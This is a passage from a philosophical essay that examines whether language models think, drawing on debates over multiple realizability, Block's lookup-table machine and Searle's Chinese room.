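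Pober argues that natural kinds can also be nested. Aluminium is a natural kind, and so is metal, the broader kind it belongs to. Anyone who identifies human pain with one physical state and canine pain with another has to explain what makes both of them pain. Pober's answer is that there can be a narrow kind for each species and a broader kind that covers them all. If thinking is similar, M could be essential to human thinking but not to thinking in general. P2 requires M to be essential to thinking in general, but all the evidence for M comes from human thinking.

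A critic can reply that something must hold a cluster together, or it is just a list. If M is what keeps our inferring, remembering and planning together, a system without M might have some of these abilities by accident and belong to another kind altogether. This worry is reasonable and, unlike P2, can be tested experimentally. In people, someone who can follow a long proof can usually also spot an error in a short one. If a model's abilities go together in much the same way, that is evidence it belongs to the broad kind, even though something other than M connects them. If the model has some of these abilities without others, in combinations never found in people, the critic's case is stronger.

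### Rejecting P2 without functionalism

A person can reject P2 without believing that mental states are functional roles. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT has a mind, but they say they are not functionalists. They claim that answering questions sensibly is strong evidence of understanding, not that understanding consists in it. They can therefore accept that something could match us exactly in behaviour and organisation and still have no mind.

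They compare this with finding Jones, knife in hand, standing over a corpse. Jones could be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to doubt that he did it. Likewise, Block's nation shows at most that evidence of a mind could be misleading, which we already knew. To base an argument about language models on such an example, a sceptic would have to identify the feature whose absence makes the nation mindless, then show that every mind needs it and that the models lack it.

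The comparison makes the evidence from conversation look somewhat stronger than it is. We suspect Jones because we know how people with knives usually come to be standing over corpses. Until recently, nearly everything that could answer a wide range of questions sensibly was a person, so we can't tell from experience how reliably such answers indicate thought in a machine. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put their accuracy well above 99%. But most of that record comes from easy cases, such as people, pets and refrigerators. This is a reason to want more evidence about language models than their conversation provides, but not a reason to accept P2.

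## How alike two mechanisms must be to count as the same

According to P1, humans think by means of a mechanism M, and according to P3, language models lack it. To check either premise, we need to know when two systems have the same mechanism. The answer depends on the grain of the description, meaning how much detail it includes. No two brains have exactly the same connections between their cells, so at a fine enough grain no two people share a mechanism for anything. At a very coarse grain, a brain and a laptop share one, because both store and transform information. A critic has to choose a grain for M and keep to it throughout the argument, and a grain fine enough to exclude language models may exclude some people as well.

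### Putnam's bet

In 1967 Putnam argued against the identity theory. If pain is a brain state, then mammals, reptiles and molluscs that are in pain must all share some physical and chemical state. The same must hold for every other mental state, so a single exception would refute the theory. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that there were exceptions. The brains of these animals differ a great deal, and species that are not closely related often evolve similar abilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the more recent example of memory, for which people use the hippocampus and bees use very different structures called mushroom bodies.

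David Lewis replied in 1969 with a lottery example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 seem to conflict. They are consistent if there is one winning number per week, and 03 won this week and 61 last week. In the same way, pain might be one physical state in people and another in molluscs. Octopuses would then be no counterexample to P1, which is only about humans. But this does not help P2, because nothing follows about language models if M is part of what thinking consists in *for humans*.

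### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that Putnam's bet looked safe because philosophers described minds coarsely and brains finely. We can say that an octopus and a person are both hungry if we mean only that they are looking for food. But they look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions, so their hunger differs when we describe it in more detail. Brains also look more alike when we ignore details. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of the human cortex in 1909, drew on 55 species of mammals and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that if we describe minds and brains at the same grain, whether coarse or fine, we will usually find one kind of brain state for each kind of mental state.

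This is a fair criticism of the octopus example, but using the same grain on both sides doesn't guarantee a match. A description of the nervous system loose enough to fit both octopuses and people might be "cells that track the body's need for food and control movement accordingly". This mostly describes what the cells do, and without the word "cells" it would also fit a robot that searches for its charger. If a critic widens M until it fits an octopus, it may no longer exclude machines.

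Bechtel and Mundale also offer evidence, relevant to P1, that people have a good deal in common. In brain-imaging studies, researchers fit each person's scan to a standard brain and then average the results. If people used very different parts of their brains for the same task, the averages should show no clear patterns, but they often do. Bechtel and Mundale acknowledge, though, that averaging also cancels out differences between people. Carrie Figdor, in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, points out that neuroscientists have their own concept, degeneracy, for cases in which different structures perform the same function. They adopted it partly because scans often show different areas at work in different people doing the same task, or in one person doing it twice.

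Bechtel and Mundale also argue that brain research has been very useful to psychologists, which would be surprising if mental states had many different physical bases. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply with an example from chess. People can play chess with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. Someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game with carved pieces would still learn something from the fact that all the pieces in the front row look alike. In the same way, we can learn what thinking is by studying brains even if brains are only one of the things that can think. McGrath and Russin regard deep neural networks, the family that includes language models, as the most plausible artificial candidates so far.

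Examining mechanisms in finer detail doesn't always reveal more differences. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brains, but all of them turn short-term memories into long-term ones using the same chain of chemical signals inside their cells. By altering one protein in the chain, researchers have bred animals that can form short-term memories but cannot make them last. The philosopher John Bickle takes this as evidence that the mechanism of memory is the same across these species. Kenneth Aizawa replies that the proteins, and the DNA that codes for them, vary from species to species. Whether a fly and a mouse have the same mechanism of memory therefore depends on whether we compare their brains, their chemical pathways or their proteins.

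### Polger and Shapiro's criteria

Not every physical difference makes for a different way of doing something. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro developed this point in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). On their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two systems are genuine cases of multiple realization if they meet four conditions:

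- The scientists who study the function, such as psychologists, class the two systems as doing the same thing.
- The scientists who study the parts, such as neuroscientists, class them as different.
- The differences between the parts help to explain how both systems do that same thing.
- These differences go beyond any that merely correspond to individual differences in how the systems perform the function.

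Polger and Shapiro sum this up by saying that the systems must be "differently the same". The compound eye of an insect and the camera-like eye of a mammal meet this condition, but the slightly different light-sensitive pigments found among people with normal colour vision do not, because people with these different pigments also see colours slightly differently.

The best-known disputed case is an experiment that Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur published in 2000. On one side of the brain in newborn ferrets, they redirected nerve fibres from the eye to a part that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. The ferrets later learned to go to one spout for a reward when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. When the experimenters flashed a light where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They could also use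 the rewired side to tell patterns of stripes apart, though they could not make out stripes as fine as a normal ferret can.

In the rewired ferrets, auditory cortex seemed to have taken over the job of visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro deny that this is multiple realization, because the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and so were not doing the same thing. Sceptics add that the rewired cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the mechanism was not so different either. Both observations are correct, but they settle the matter only if we compare function and mechanism in fine detail. Short-sighted people also see worse than others, and we still say that they see. The experiment does show that a piece of cortex can support vision without being in the usual place. A critic should therefore be wary of defining M by its location in the brain, for example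 as the frontal areas that people use for reasoning.

We cannot use Polger and Shapiro's criteria to decide whether a language model reasons, because we would have to decide that before we could apply them. The model that worked out that Ines keeps the parrot certainly has different parts from a person who does so. But the criteria also require the model and the person to perform the same psychological function, and Polger and Shapiro insist that giving the same answers in the same circumstances is not enough to establish this.

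Polger and Shapiro place the burden of proof on those who believe in multiple realization. *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* suggests that philosophers accept it too easily because they think of the mind as a computer. A program can run on many kinds of hardware, so it seems obvious that a mind could too. Polger and Shapiro answer that something can be like a computation in some respects without being one. We could describe digestion as a function that takes undigested food as input and gives digested food as output, but this is a poor reason to regard the stomach as a computer.

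This is a good reason not to assume that language models are simply minds on different hardware, but it is no reason to accept P2. Polger and Shapiro think that multiple realization is relatively rare, whereas P2 requires that thinking never happens without M. The claim that nothing built like a language model could think needs evidence as much as the claim that a model does think.

### Cao's case for biology

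The most challenging argument about grain comes from Rosa Cao, a functionalist. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she accepts that a state counts as mental because of what it does, but argues that the brain does so much that perhaps nothing else could do it all. She argues against a popular thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, while you go on talking as before. Her argument has roughly four steps.

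1. Neurons do more than fire or stay silent. They respond to many chemicals, including nitric oxide, a gas that can affect cells without passing through the usual connections between them. Other brain cells, called glia, help to regulate those connections, and in fruit flies some glia directly control behaviour such as the startle response. Timing matters too, because a reaction that comes too late may be useless. Neurons also modify themselves, so what a neuron does now affects how it will respond to the same input later.
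2. All of this belongs to the functional role of a neuron. A chip that copied only the electrical pulses would not have the same inputs and outputs.
3. A job with many requirements rules out most candidates. The molecule ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them, so a replacement for it would have to do both. Simulating the chemistry doesn't obviously help, since even a fraction of a millisecond of one interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computation. A full simulation might be impossible in the time and space a brain has available.
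4. If only living cells can meet all the requirements, then functionalists should expect only biological systems to have minds like ours.

A functionalist who accepts this would agree with an identity theorist about which things have minds, but for a different reason. Pelczar contrasts Cao with Ned Block in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Block thinks biology may contribute something to the mind apart from its function, while Cao thinks it is needed only because nothing else could perform the function. Pelczar's own view is much less demanding than either. He holds that what a brain thinks depends only on how the signals leaving it depend on the signals entering it, whatever happens in between.

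Cao's account of the brain is convincing, and it is a serious problem for the idea of a perfect silicon copy of a person. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, a talk mainly about consciousness, Godfrey-Smith (2023) credits her with the related point that functional similarity is a matter of degree. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, or two events are slightly less synchronised, the copy is doing something slightly different. The question of whether it is a *perfect* functional duplicate then has no sensible answer.

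But if similarity comes in degrees, we need to know how much of it thinking requires. Godfrey-Smith grants that this point about grain does not show that the biological details matter. The timing of neurons differs slightly from person to person, and in the same person from day to day. Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical signal, so a cup of coffee changes a person's brain chemistry. They may then solve the puzzle about the pets a little faster, but we would not say that they had stopped reasoning or had begun to reason in a different sense. To turn Cao's argument into a defence of P2, a critic must show that the chemistry is part of the reasoning itself, and not only part of what keeps a living reasoner alert.

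Cao limits her doubts to the whole collection of states and processes that make up the mental life of an ordinary organism. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities, which people or animals show under restricted conditions, because far fewer features of the brain matter to these capacities. She describes some artificial networks, including models of vision, as relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow capacities.

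The puzzle about Ines looks like such a case. It has a handful of clues, no time limit and a definite answer, so anyone who claims that solving it requires nitric oxide needs to explain why. Proving theorems may be similar. A language model can do many such things, but Cao's concession applies to each separately, and it doesn't follow that a system with enough narrow capacities has a mind like ours. Someone persuaded by her argument could hold that models reason about particular problems but have nothing like a human mental life. That position is more plausible than the conclusion that they don't think at all.

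She also warns against an easy argument on the other side, which concludes that problem-solving can happen in any material because the same answer can be spoken or displayed on a screen. This shows only that the answer can take many forms. We can read a chess move off a screen because we know how to translate it, but that doesn't show how many kinds of process could have chosen the move.

### Eyes that do the same thing differently

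Shapiro also argues that multiple realization is unimportant as well as rare. Two things with the same function count as different realizations of it only if they differ in the properties that matter to performing it. But then, he argues, they belong to different kinds and have almost nothing else in common. All mousetraps can catch mice, for example, but he calls this law "numbingly dull". Applied to language models, the argument would be that if they reason differently from us, little that we know about human reasoning will be true of them, and calling both "reasoning" will teach us nothing.

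Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, answers with a comparison between the eyes of horseshoe crabs and those of mammals. Both use lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated light receptor dampens the signals from its neighbours. This exaggerates differences in brightness and makes edges easier to see. But the two eyes achieve it by different means:

| | Horseshoe crab | Mammal |
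|---|---|---|
| Type of eye | Compound, with about 1,000 units | Single lens, like a camera |
| Cells responsible | Branches of the cells that carry the signal to the brain | Separate "horizontal" cells that link receptors |
| Arrangement | An almost random tangle | Orderly layers, with specific connections |
| Chemical messenger | Histamine | GABA |

No one would expect the crab's circuit to work in a mammal's eye, but the similarity between them goes well beyond both being eyes. Both animals see an illusion called Mach bands, in which a light or dark stripe appears where a gradual change in brightness ends. On the standard theory, lateral inhibition explains the illusion in both. Weiskopf cautions that this theory may be wrong, partly because the bands do not seem to appear at sharp edges, where it predicts them. His main point would hold even if the theory were wrong, because both eyes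 would still sharpen contrast by lateral inhibition. Engineers have also built lateral inhibition into silicon chips, which contain no chemical messengers.

Shapiro draws the opposite lesson from lateral inhibition. If evolution keeps arriving at the same solution, there may be only a few ways to build a working eye. Weiskopf replies that such constraints often concern how the parts work together, not what they are made of. Insisting that anything with the right organisation is therefore physically similar would ignore the classifications neuroscientists use and assume that there is no multiple realization instead of showing it.

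Weiskopf's reply is the stronger one, because lateral inhibition is a mechanism described at an intermediate level of detail. Knowing that a system uses it tells us more than knowing that the system can see, but much less than a list of its cells and chemicals would. A good candidate for M would be described at a similar level. It might be a process that applies a rule to anything with the right structure, regardless of subject, and a crow, a person and a computer could each carry it out with different parts. If M is of this kind, P3 no longer follows from the fact that language models run on chips, and we would have to look for M inside them.

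Crows provide good evidence that some kind of reasoning by analogy does not require a layered cortex like ours, which birds lack. Biologists once took this lack as a sign that birds could not be very intelligent. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues trained two hooded crows to choose a card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number. They then showed the crows cards on which only a relation could match. For instance, if the sample had two shapes of the same size, the correct card had two other shapes that were the same size as each other. The crows chose correctly about three-quarters of the time, though nobody had trained them to match relations and two birds are a small sample.

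It matters here too how finely the mechanism is described. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls and found that some areas contain repeating, column-like circuits resembling those in the mammalian cortex. A defender of P2 could propose that M is this type of circuit. M would then no longer be peculiar to humans or even to mammals, and the defender would have to explain why the arrangement of the circuit is essential to thinking and the living cells are not, or why both are.

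### Whether people share one mechanism

The philosopher Terence Horgan remarked in 1993 that "multiple realizability might well begin at home". He meant that different people, or even one person at different moments, might have the same thought through quite different brain processes. If so, there may be no single M for P1 to refer to.

There is evidence from nervous systems much simpler than the human brain that circuits with very different settings can produce almost the same activity. Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit of neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of their connections. About 450,000 versions, or roughly 2%, produced a rhythm within the range that biologists had recorded in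 real animals. Some of these had almost identical rhythms despite very different settings, because a change in one setting compensated for a change in another.

A simulation can show only what is possible, but measurements in crabs later showed two- to fourfold differences between animals in the properties of the same cell. Whether the versions count as one mechanism or hundreds of thousands depends on how finely we distinguish mechanisms. They all have the same three cells in the same arrangement, so an engineer might call them one design with many settings. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that Polger and Shapiro's criteria would probably exclude many cases like this, in which a living system keeps working despite changes to its parts. She concludes that the criteria leave out something important about biology.

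Differences between people can be larger than differences in settings. Many people say they think in words, but others report having hardly any inner voice, so a critic could not easily identify M with one. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, which psychologists had thought people do partly by talking to themselves.

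Nedergaard and Lupyan grouped participants by what they reported about their inner speech, and did not test logical reasoning. Still, nobody would suggest that the 46 people who reported little inner speech don't think. If their reports are accurate, thinking does not require a constant inner voice, even though some people think with one.

People can also differ in the steps they take to do arithmetic. Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues (1996) asked adults how they had just solved sums such as 7 + 8. People said they had remembered the answer on about 70% of the problems and had used another procedure, such as counting up or starting from an easier sum, on the rest. These reports can be wrong, but experiments can also reveal differences in method. Michael Frank and David Barner (2012) studied children in India who had learned to add by imagining the beads of an abacus. Doing a language task at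 the same time interfered relatively little with their addition, but it disrupted the addition of people without the training. This suggests that the children were calculating with images, where most people rely partly on words.

If we compare mechanisms by the steps people take, P1 is false for mental addition, because humans add by more than one mechanism. Anyone who excluded a language model because it doesn't carry digits as schoolchildren do would also have to exclude the children who use an imaginary abacus. Artificial networks vary in this way too, and researchers have found that even similar ones can learn different algorithms for the same sum.

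A defender of P1 can reply that all these people, whether they use words, beads or memory, represent quantities, keep track of partial results and can usually notice when an answer is far too large. This may well be true, but it describes M more abstractly than before, and a language model might also represent quantities and keep track of partial results. A critic can make P1 secure by choosing a coarse grain, or P3 by choosing a fine one. It is much harder to find a grain at which both are clearly true, and P2 would still need a defence at that grain.

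Neurons are the obvious candidate, since everyone who adds uses them and language models have none. But the fact that all humans have neurons supports P2 only very weakly, because all humans also have kidneys.

### The specificity problem

Some traits that all people share may have nothing to do with what thinking is. Grzankowski and colleagues call the difficulty of identifying these traits the specificity problem. Their example is that people typically feel bad when they meet evidence against something they believe. On a very detailed account of belief, such as one that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum proposed in 2018, this discomfort is part of what belief is, so a system that never felt it might not count as having beliefs. On a very coarse account, such as Dennett's, even a simple chatbot or a chess computer might count.

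Suppose Omar has told everyone that the missing parrot is Ruth's, and then learns that it is Ines's. He will probably feel a twinge of annoyance. If the twinge matters to belief because of how it feels, then belief requires a certain kind of experience, and that claim needs a separate argument. If it matters because of what it does, the relevant effects are that people sometimes check the evidence again and sometimes look for excuses to ignore it. A system could do either without any discomfort, and we could test whether a language model does either.

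It also seems possible to have beliefs without the twinge. If Omar calmly accepted the news and apologised to Ruth, we would think him unusually reasonable, but we would still think he had believed the parrot was hers. A defender of the detailed account might answer that someone who gave up *every* opinion without resistance would be only guessing or repeating what they had heard. This is partly right, and it is a fair worry about chatbots that change their answers whenever a user objects. But what they lack is a tendency to keep a well-supported opinion until there is a good reason to drop it. Discomfort may help people do this, but it may also make them hold on for too long.

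Grzankowski and colleagues raise the problem because it affects how we should interpret a model's mistakes. If a model fails at almost everything a capacity should let it do, it probably lacks the capacity, but hardly anyone would say that a model must succeed and fail on exactly the same questions as people to have it. The difficult cases are in between, where a model makes mistakes no person would make but does as well as people, or better, on other tasks that seem to need the same capacity. Whether those mistakes count as evidence that the model lacks the capacity depends on which features of the human capacity we take to define it.

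Research on differences among people can show that a feature isn't essential to reasoning, but not that it is. If some people reason well without a constant inner voice, for example, then reasoning doesn't require one. If everyone has a feature, we can't learn from studies of people whether it defines reasoning or merely accompanies it in our species, because nobody lacks it. We would have to look at other animals and at machines, and whether they reason is often the question in dispute.

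## Mechanisms that would show a system is not thinking

A critic can reject P2, the claim that every thinker must have the human mechanism, and still hold that some mechanisms rule thinking out. Similarly, people can run a marathon with very different strides, but someone who takes a taxi for most of the course hasn't run it. Rejecting P2 therefore doesn't show that only a system's behaviour matters.

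An argument of this kind has two premises, in which L stands for the disqualifying mechanism:

- E1: Nothing that produces its answers only by mechanism L is thinking when it answers.
- E2: Language models produce their answers only by mechanism L.
- Conclusion: Language models are not thinking when they answer.

The argument is valid and makes no claim about how people think, so it does not deny thought to octopuses or Martians for being unlike us. But the critic has to say what L is and show that language models work that way. The best-known candidate is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output and does no other computation.

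### Block's machine

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote that a definition of thinking must involve the way a machine arrives at its responses. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) traces the lookup-table argument to a casual remark McCarthy made that year and credits Ned Block with the first thorough analysis.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), starts from a definition that an admirer of Turing's test might give: intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block then imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party replies sensibly throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

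The machine itself is simple. If you type sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints the next sentence, B. If you then type C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything, so it satisfies the definition. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun is the clever one. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

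Block compares the machine to Jones, who holds his own against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. But for Block, the machine's main defect is its very elementary processing rather than its borrowing. He says it would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers behind it. On Block's view, then, critics who say that language models merely echo what people have written must show that a model does very little with what it got from people, not just that its abilities came from them.

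Block says that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. This richness may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, but Block admits to having no full account of it. Block can still reject a definition of intelligence that the machine satisfies, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

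McDermott thinks we dismiss the lookup table too quickly. Suppose scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind so well that we credited it with thought. An automatic procedure could then speed up the program by storing more and calculating less, until only a table was left. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we granted the original program.

Compilers already do this on a small scale. If a programmer writes 27 + 38, the compiler may replace it with 65, so the finished program prints the same answer without adding. A change can therefore preserve a program's answers without preserving the process that produced them. McDermott's example still makes it hard to say at which step the thinking would stop, since each step removes only a little calculation. Block could accept borderline cases and still deny that the final table thinks.

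### How large the table would be

Suppose a table had to contain a reply to every possible message of 20 tokens, which is about 15 words, and that there were 50,000 different tokens. The number of messages would be:

50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

Block's machine would need a table of about 10⁹⁴ replies to cover every possible 20-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so every atom would have to store about a hundred trillion replies. Most of these messages would be gibberish, but the machine has to respond sensibly to them too, because people can type gibberish. Each additional token makes the table 50,000 times larger.

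Block considers a more selective table. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned the question round and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, makes assumptions that are extremely generous to the table. Its memory fills the universe and holds one bit in each Planck volume, a region unimaginably smaller than an atom. English speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, and every extra bit doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. A memory of N bits is therefore full after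 t seconds, where:

t = log₂ N / 16.7

For a memory the size of the universe, N is about 2⁶¹⁰, so t is about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and correspondingly larger, t would increase by less than a second. These figures ignore the time signals take to travel, and a reply stored on the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber accounts for this delay, the limit falls to about 27 seconds.

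### Whether it matters that the table is impossible

Block knew that the machine could not be built, but argued that it only had to be logically possible, because the definition was meant to capture what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary case can refute a definition. Suppose someone defined a genuine signature as any mark that looks exactly like the person's usual one. A perfect forgery would fit that definition without being genuine, even if no forger had ever been good enough to produce one.

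Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing was not offering a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that any actual machine that does well in the imitation game thinks, so a machine that could not exist is no counterexample. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants Block's point that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that, with very weak assumptions about what is physically possible, a pass can show that a machine isn't relying on memorised replies.

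I think both sides are right, because they are discussing different claims. Block's machine refutes the claim that thinking consists in giving sensible replies, but not the claim that sensible replies are good evidence of thinking, since no real machine could produce a long conversation the way Block's does.

Daniel Dennett, who has little interest in inner mechanisms, suggested amending the definition so that sensible replies count only if the system produces them without this explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block points out that this concedes the argument, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition hard to state. Our own minds may only postpone this growth for long enough to be useful, and if that is enough for us, a cleverly compressed table might qualify too.

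So E1 is plausible if L is a lookup table, but then E2 is false of language models. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Its training text was between 4 and 15 terabytes, so the model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text and cannot be storing all of it, let alone a reply to every possible message.

Gilestro infers that the model must have extracted general patterns. That must be true to some extent, but the model could also be small because it has left out most of the text, and the patterns might be shallow. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If you mentioned your father, it might ask, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block suggests that a modest table combined with tricks like this might do as well in conversation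 as most people, since people get bored and lose track. The size of the table rules out a machine that has memorised everything, but not one that uses a large collection of tricks, which is a much more realistic candidate for L.

### Two ways to add

The problem with a table is easier to see in arithmetic, where we know exactly what the alternative is. There are 10¹⁰ whole numbers of up to ten digits, counting zero, so a table of the sums of every pair needs 10²⁰ entries. At a billion entries per second, it would take more than 3,000 years to fill in.

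Column addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a short rule for carrying. The result in each column depends only on its two digits and the carry, so the method works for numbers of any length. In a lookup table that stores each complete sum separately, the entry for 27 + 38 doesn't help with 27 + 39. Extending the table from ten-digit numbers to eleven-digit numbers would take a hundred times as many entries, while column addition would need nothing new.

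The two methods also produce different errors. If someone miscopies one entry in the table, one sum in 10²⁰ is wrong. But a person who has learned that 7 + 8 is 16 will make a mistake whenever a 7 stands above an 8, which happens in about a tenth of all sums of ten-digit numbers. A system's mistakes can therefore be a clue to its method, even if it is nearly always right.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque considers a harder task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A table of the answers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it could not exist. Levesque argues that any system that does the task without outside help must break the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results, and that we would call any such procedure addition, however strange it looked.

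One of Levesque's cases shows that using a big table does not by itself rule out thinking. Suppose a person has a device that stores all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers. If they use it once to answer one question, they are only looking up the answer. But they could also add twenty numbers by using it repeatedly, keeping a running total and handling the carries. Levesque counts this as real addition that treats each ten-digit number as a single digit, much as most of us simply remember 7 + 8. So a critic who finds memorised material inside a language model has not yet found L, because the model may use that material in a further process rather than return it as the whole answer.

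### The Chinese room

Many people regard John Searle's Chinese room as another mechanism that rules out thinking. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. He does not know it, but the symbols coming in are questions about a story, and the symbols he passes back answer them as well as a native speaker would.

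- C1: In the room, Searle carries out the same program as a computer that answers questions in Chinese.
- C2: Searle does not understand Chinese.
- C3: If carrying out this program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who carried it out would understand Chinese.
- Conclusion: Carrying out this program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Nothing depends on the details of the program, so Searle concludes that no program is enough by itself.

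According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper he works on, and the whole system understands Chinese. On this view C3 is false, because a system can understand even if the person carrying out its steps does not. Searle answers that he could memorise all the rules, do the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

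Gilestro objects that Searle's argument would prove that people don't understand language either, since no area of the brain does so on its own. This is a good reply to the original story, but it is less effective against the version in which Searle has memorised the rules, because he is then the whole system.

But that version also assumes that if anything in Searle understood Chinese, Searle would know. Levesque gives a reason to doubt this. Someone could memorise the rules for column addition, with unfamiliar marks in place of digits, and add correctly without ever having heard of addition. Levesque also points out that what you learn by memorising a book depends on the book. If it were a good Chinese–English manual, you would learn Chinese. Searle needs a book that would let you produce perfect Chinese without learning any, and Levesque thinks we have no reason to believe one could exist.

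The comparison with addition works better for reasoning than for meaning. A person who is given some digits and produces the right ones in response has added. But Searle objects that he would not know that a certain symbol refers to hamburgers, and it isn't obvious that he could learn this through any amount of skill with the symbols. His supporters still need an argument that the whole system could not know it, and his critics can't assume that it does just because its answers are good.

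Searle's Chinese room argument applies to programs of every kind. He applies it equally to a robot with a camera and to a program that simulates every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he says that the possibility of getting the same answers by different formal principles "is not the point at all". If he is right, a language model is no worse off than any other program, so his argument does not support critics who think that models fail because of the particular way they work.

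The argument is mainly about meaning, since Searle uses it to argue that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who use the computer. It also involves consciousness, though less openly. We feel sure of C2 because we imagine being in Searle's place and finding the symbols meaningless, and Shieber notes Dennett's objection that Searle really thinks consciousness is what's missing. In a later summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle mentions both, denying that a program is sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

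Searle uses mechanism to explain why *we* understand. He holds that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that anything else that understands must have equivalent powers. This sounds like P2, but Searle doesn't say what the powers are, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have them. He treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

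### Generality instead of resemblance

If neither resemblance to people nor good answers can decide whether a system is competent, we need to judge it by some other feature of its mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) look for general and flexible computations. So they would accept a system that adds by an unfamiliar method, but not one that looks up sums in a table. They would also reject a collection of tricks that breaks down whenever a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

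Millière and Rathkopf define mechanistic chauvinism as the assumption that any substantive difference from the human strategy is evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even when the model does as well as people or better. This definition covers critics who expect an unfamiliar method to fail on new cases, but not quite a defender of P2, who can admit that the method is completely general and still deny that using it is thinking. Their slogan for the chauvinist's position, "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds", does describe that defender.

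Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the only standard we have. People are the only undisputed example of thinkers who use language, and language models learned from what people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. But they follow the philosopher Ali Boyle in treating those abilities as "investigative kinds", which tell researchers what to look for at first but don't set conditions that every thinker must meet. Research on a language model's memory, for example, might start from human memory and end with a new category.

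They add that whether a model has some competence should be an empirical question. If a competence is defined partly by how brains physically carry it out, no computer could have it, and no experiment would be relevant. They therefore recommend comparing algorithms and leaving the physical details aside.

The point about investigative kinds is persuasive. We can learn what a clock is from a pendulum clock without requiring every clock to have a pendulum. The other argument is weaker, because some questions are settled by definition. Margarine can't be butter, however good it tastes, because butter comes from milk. A defender of P2 may think "reasoning" is a word of this kind, and wanting to keep the question open for research doesn't show otherwise. Still, the defender needs to justify the definition, since the case for P2 rests entirely on it.

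### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator uses a general method to correctly add any two numbers that fit on its display. If generality were enough for thinking, the calculator would think, which few people believe. Searle uses an adding machine as an example of something that understands "exactly nothing".
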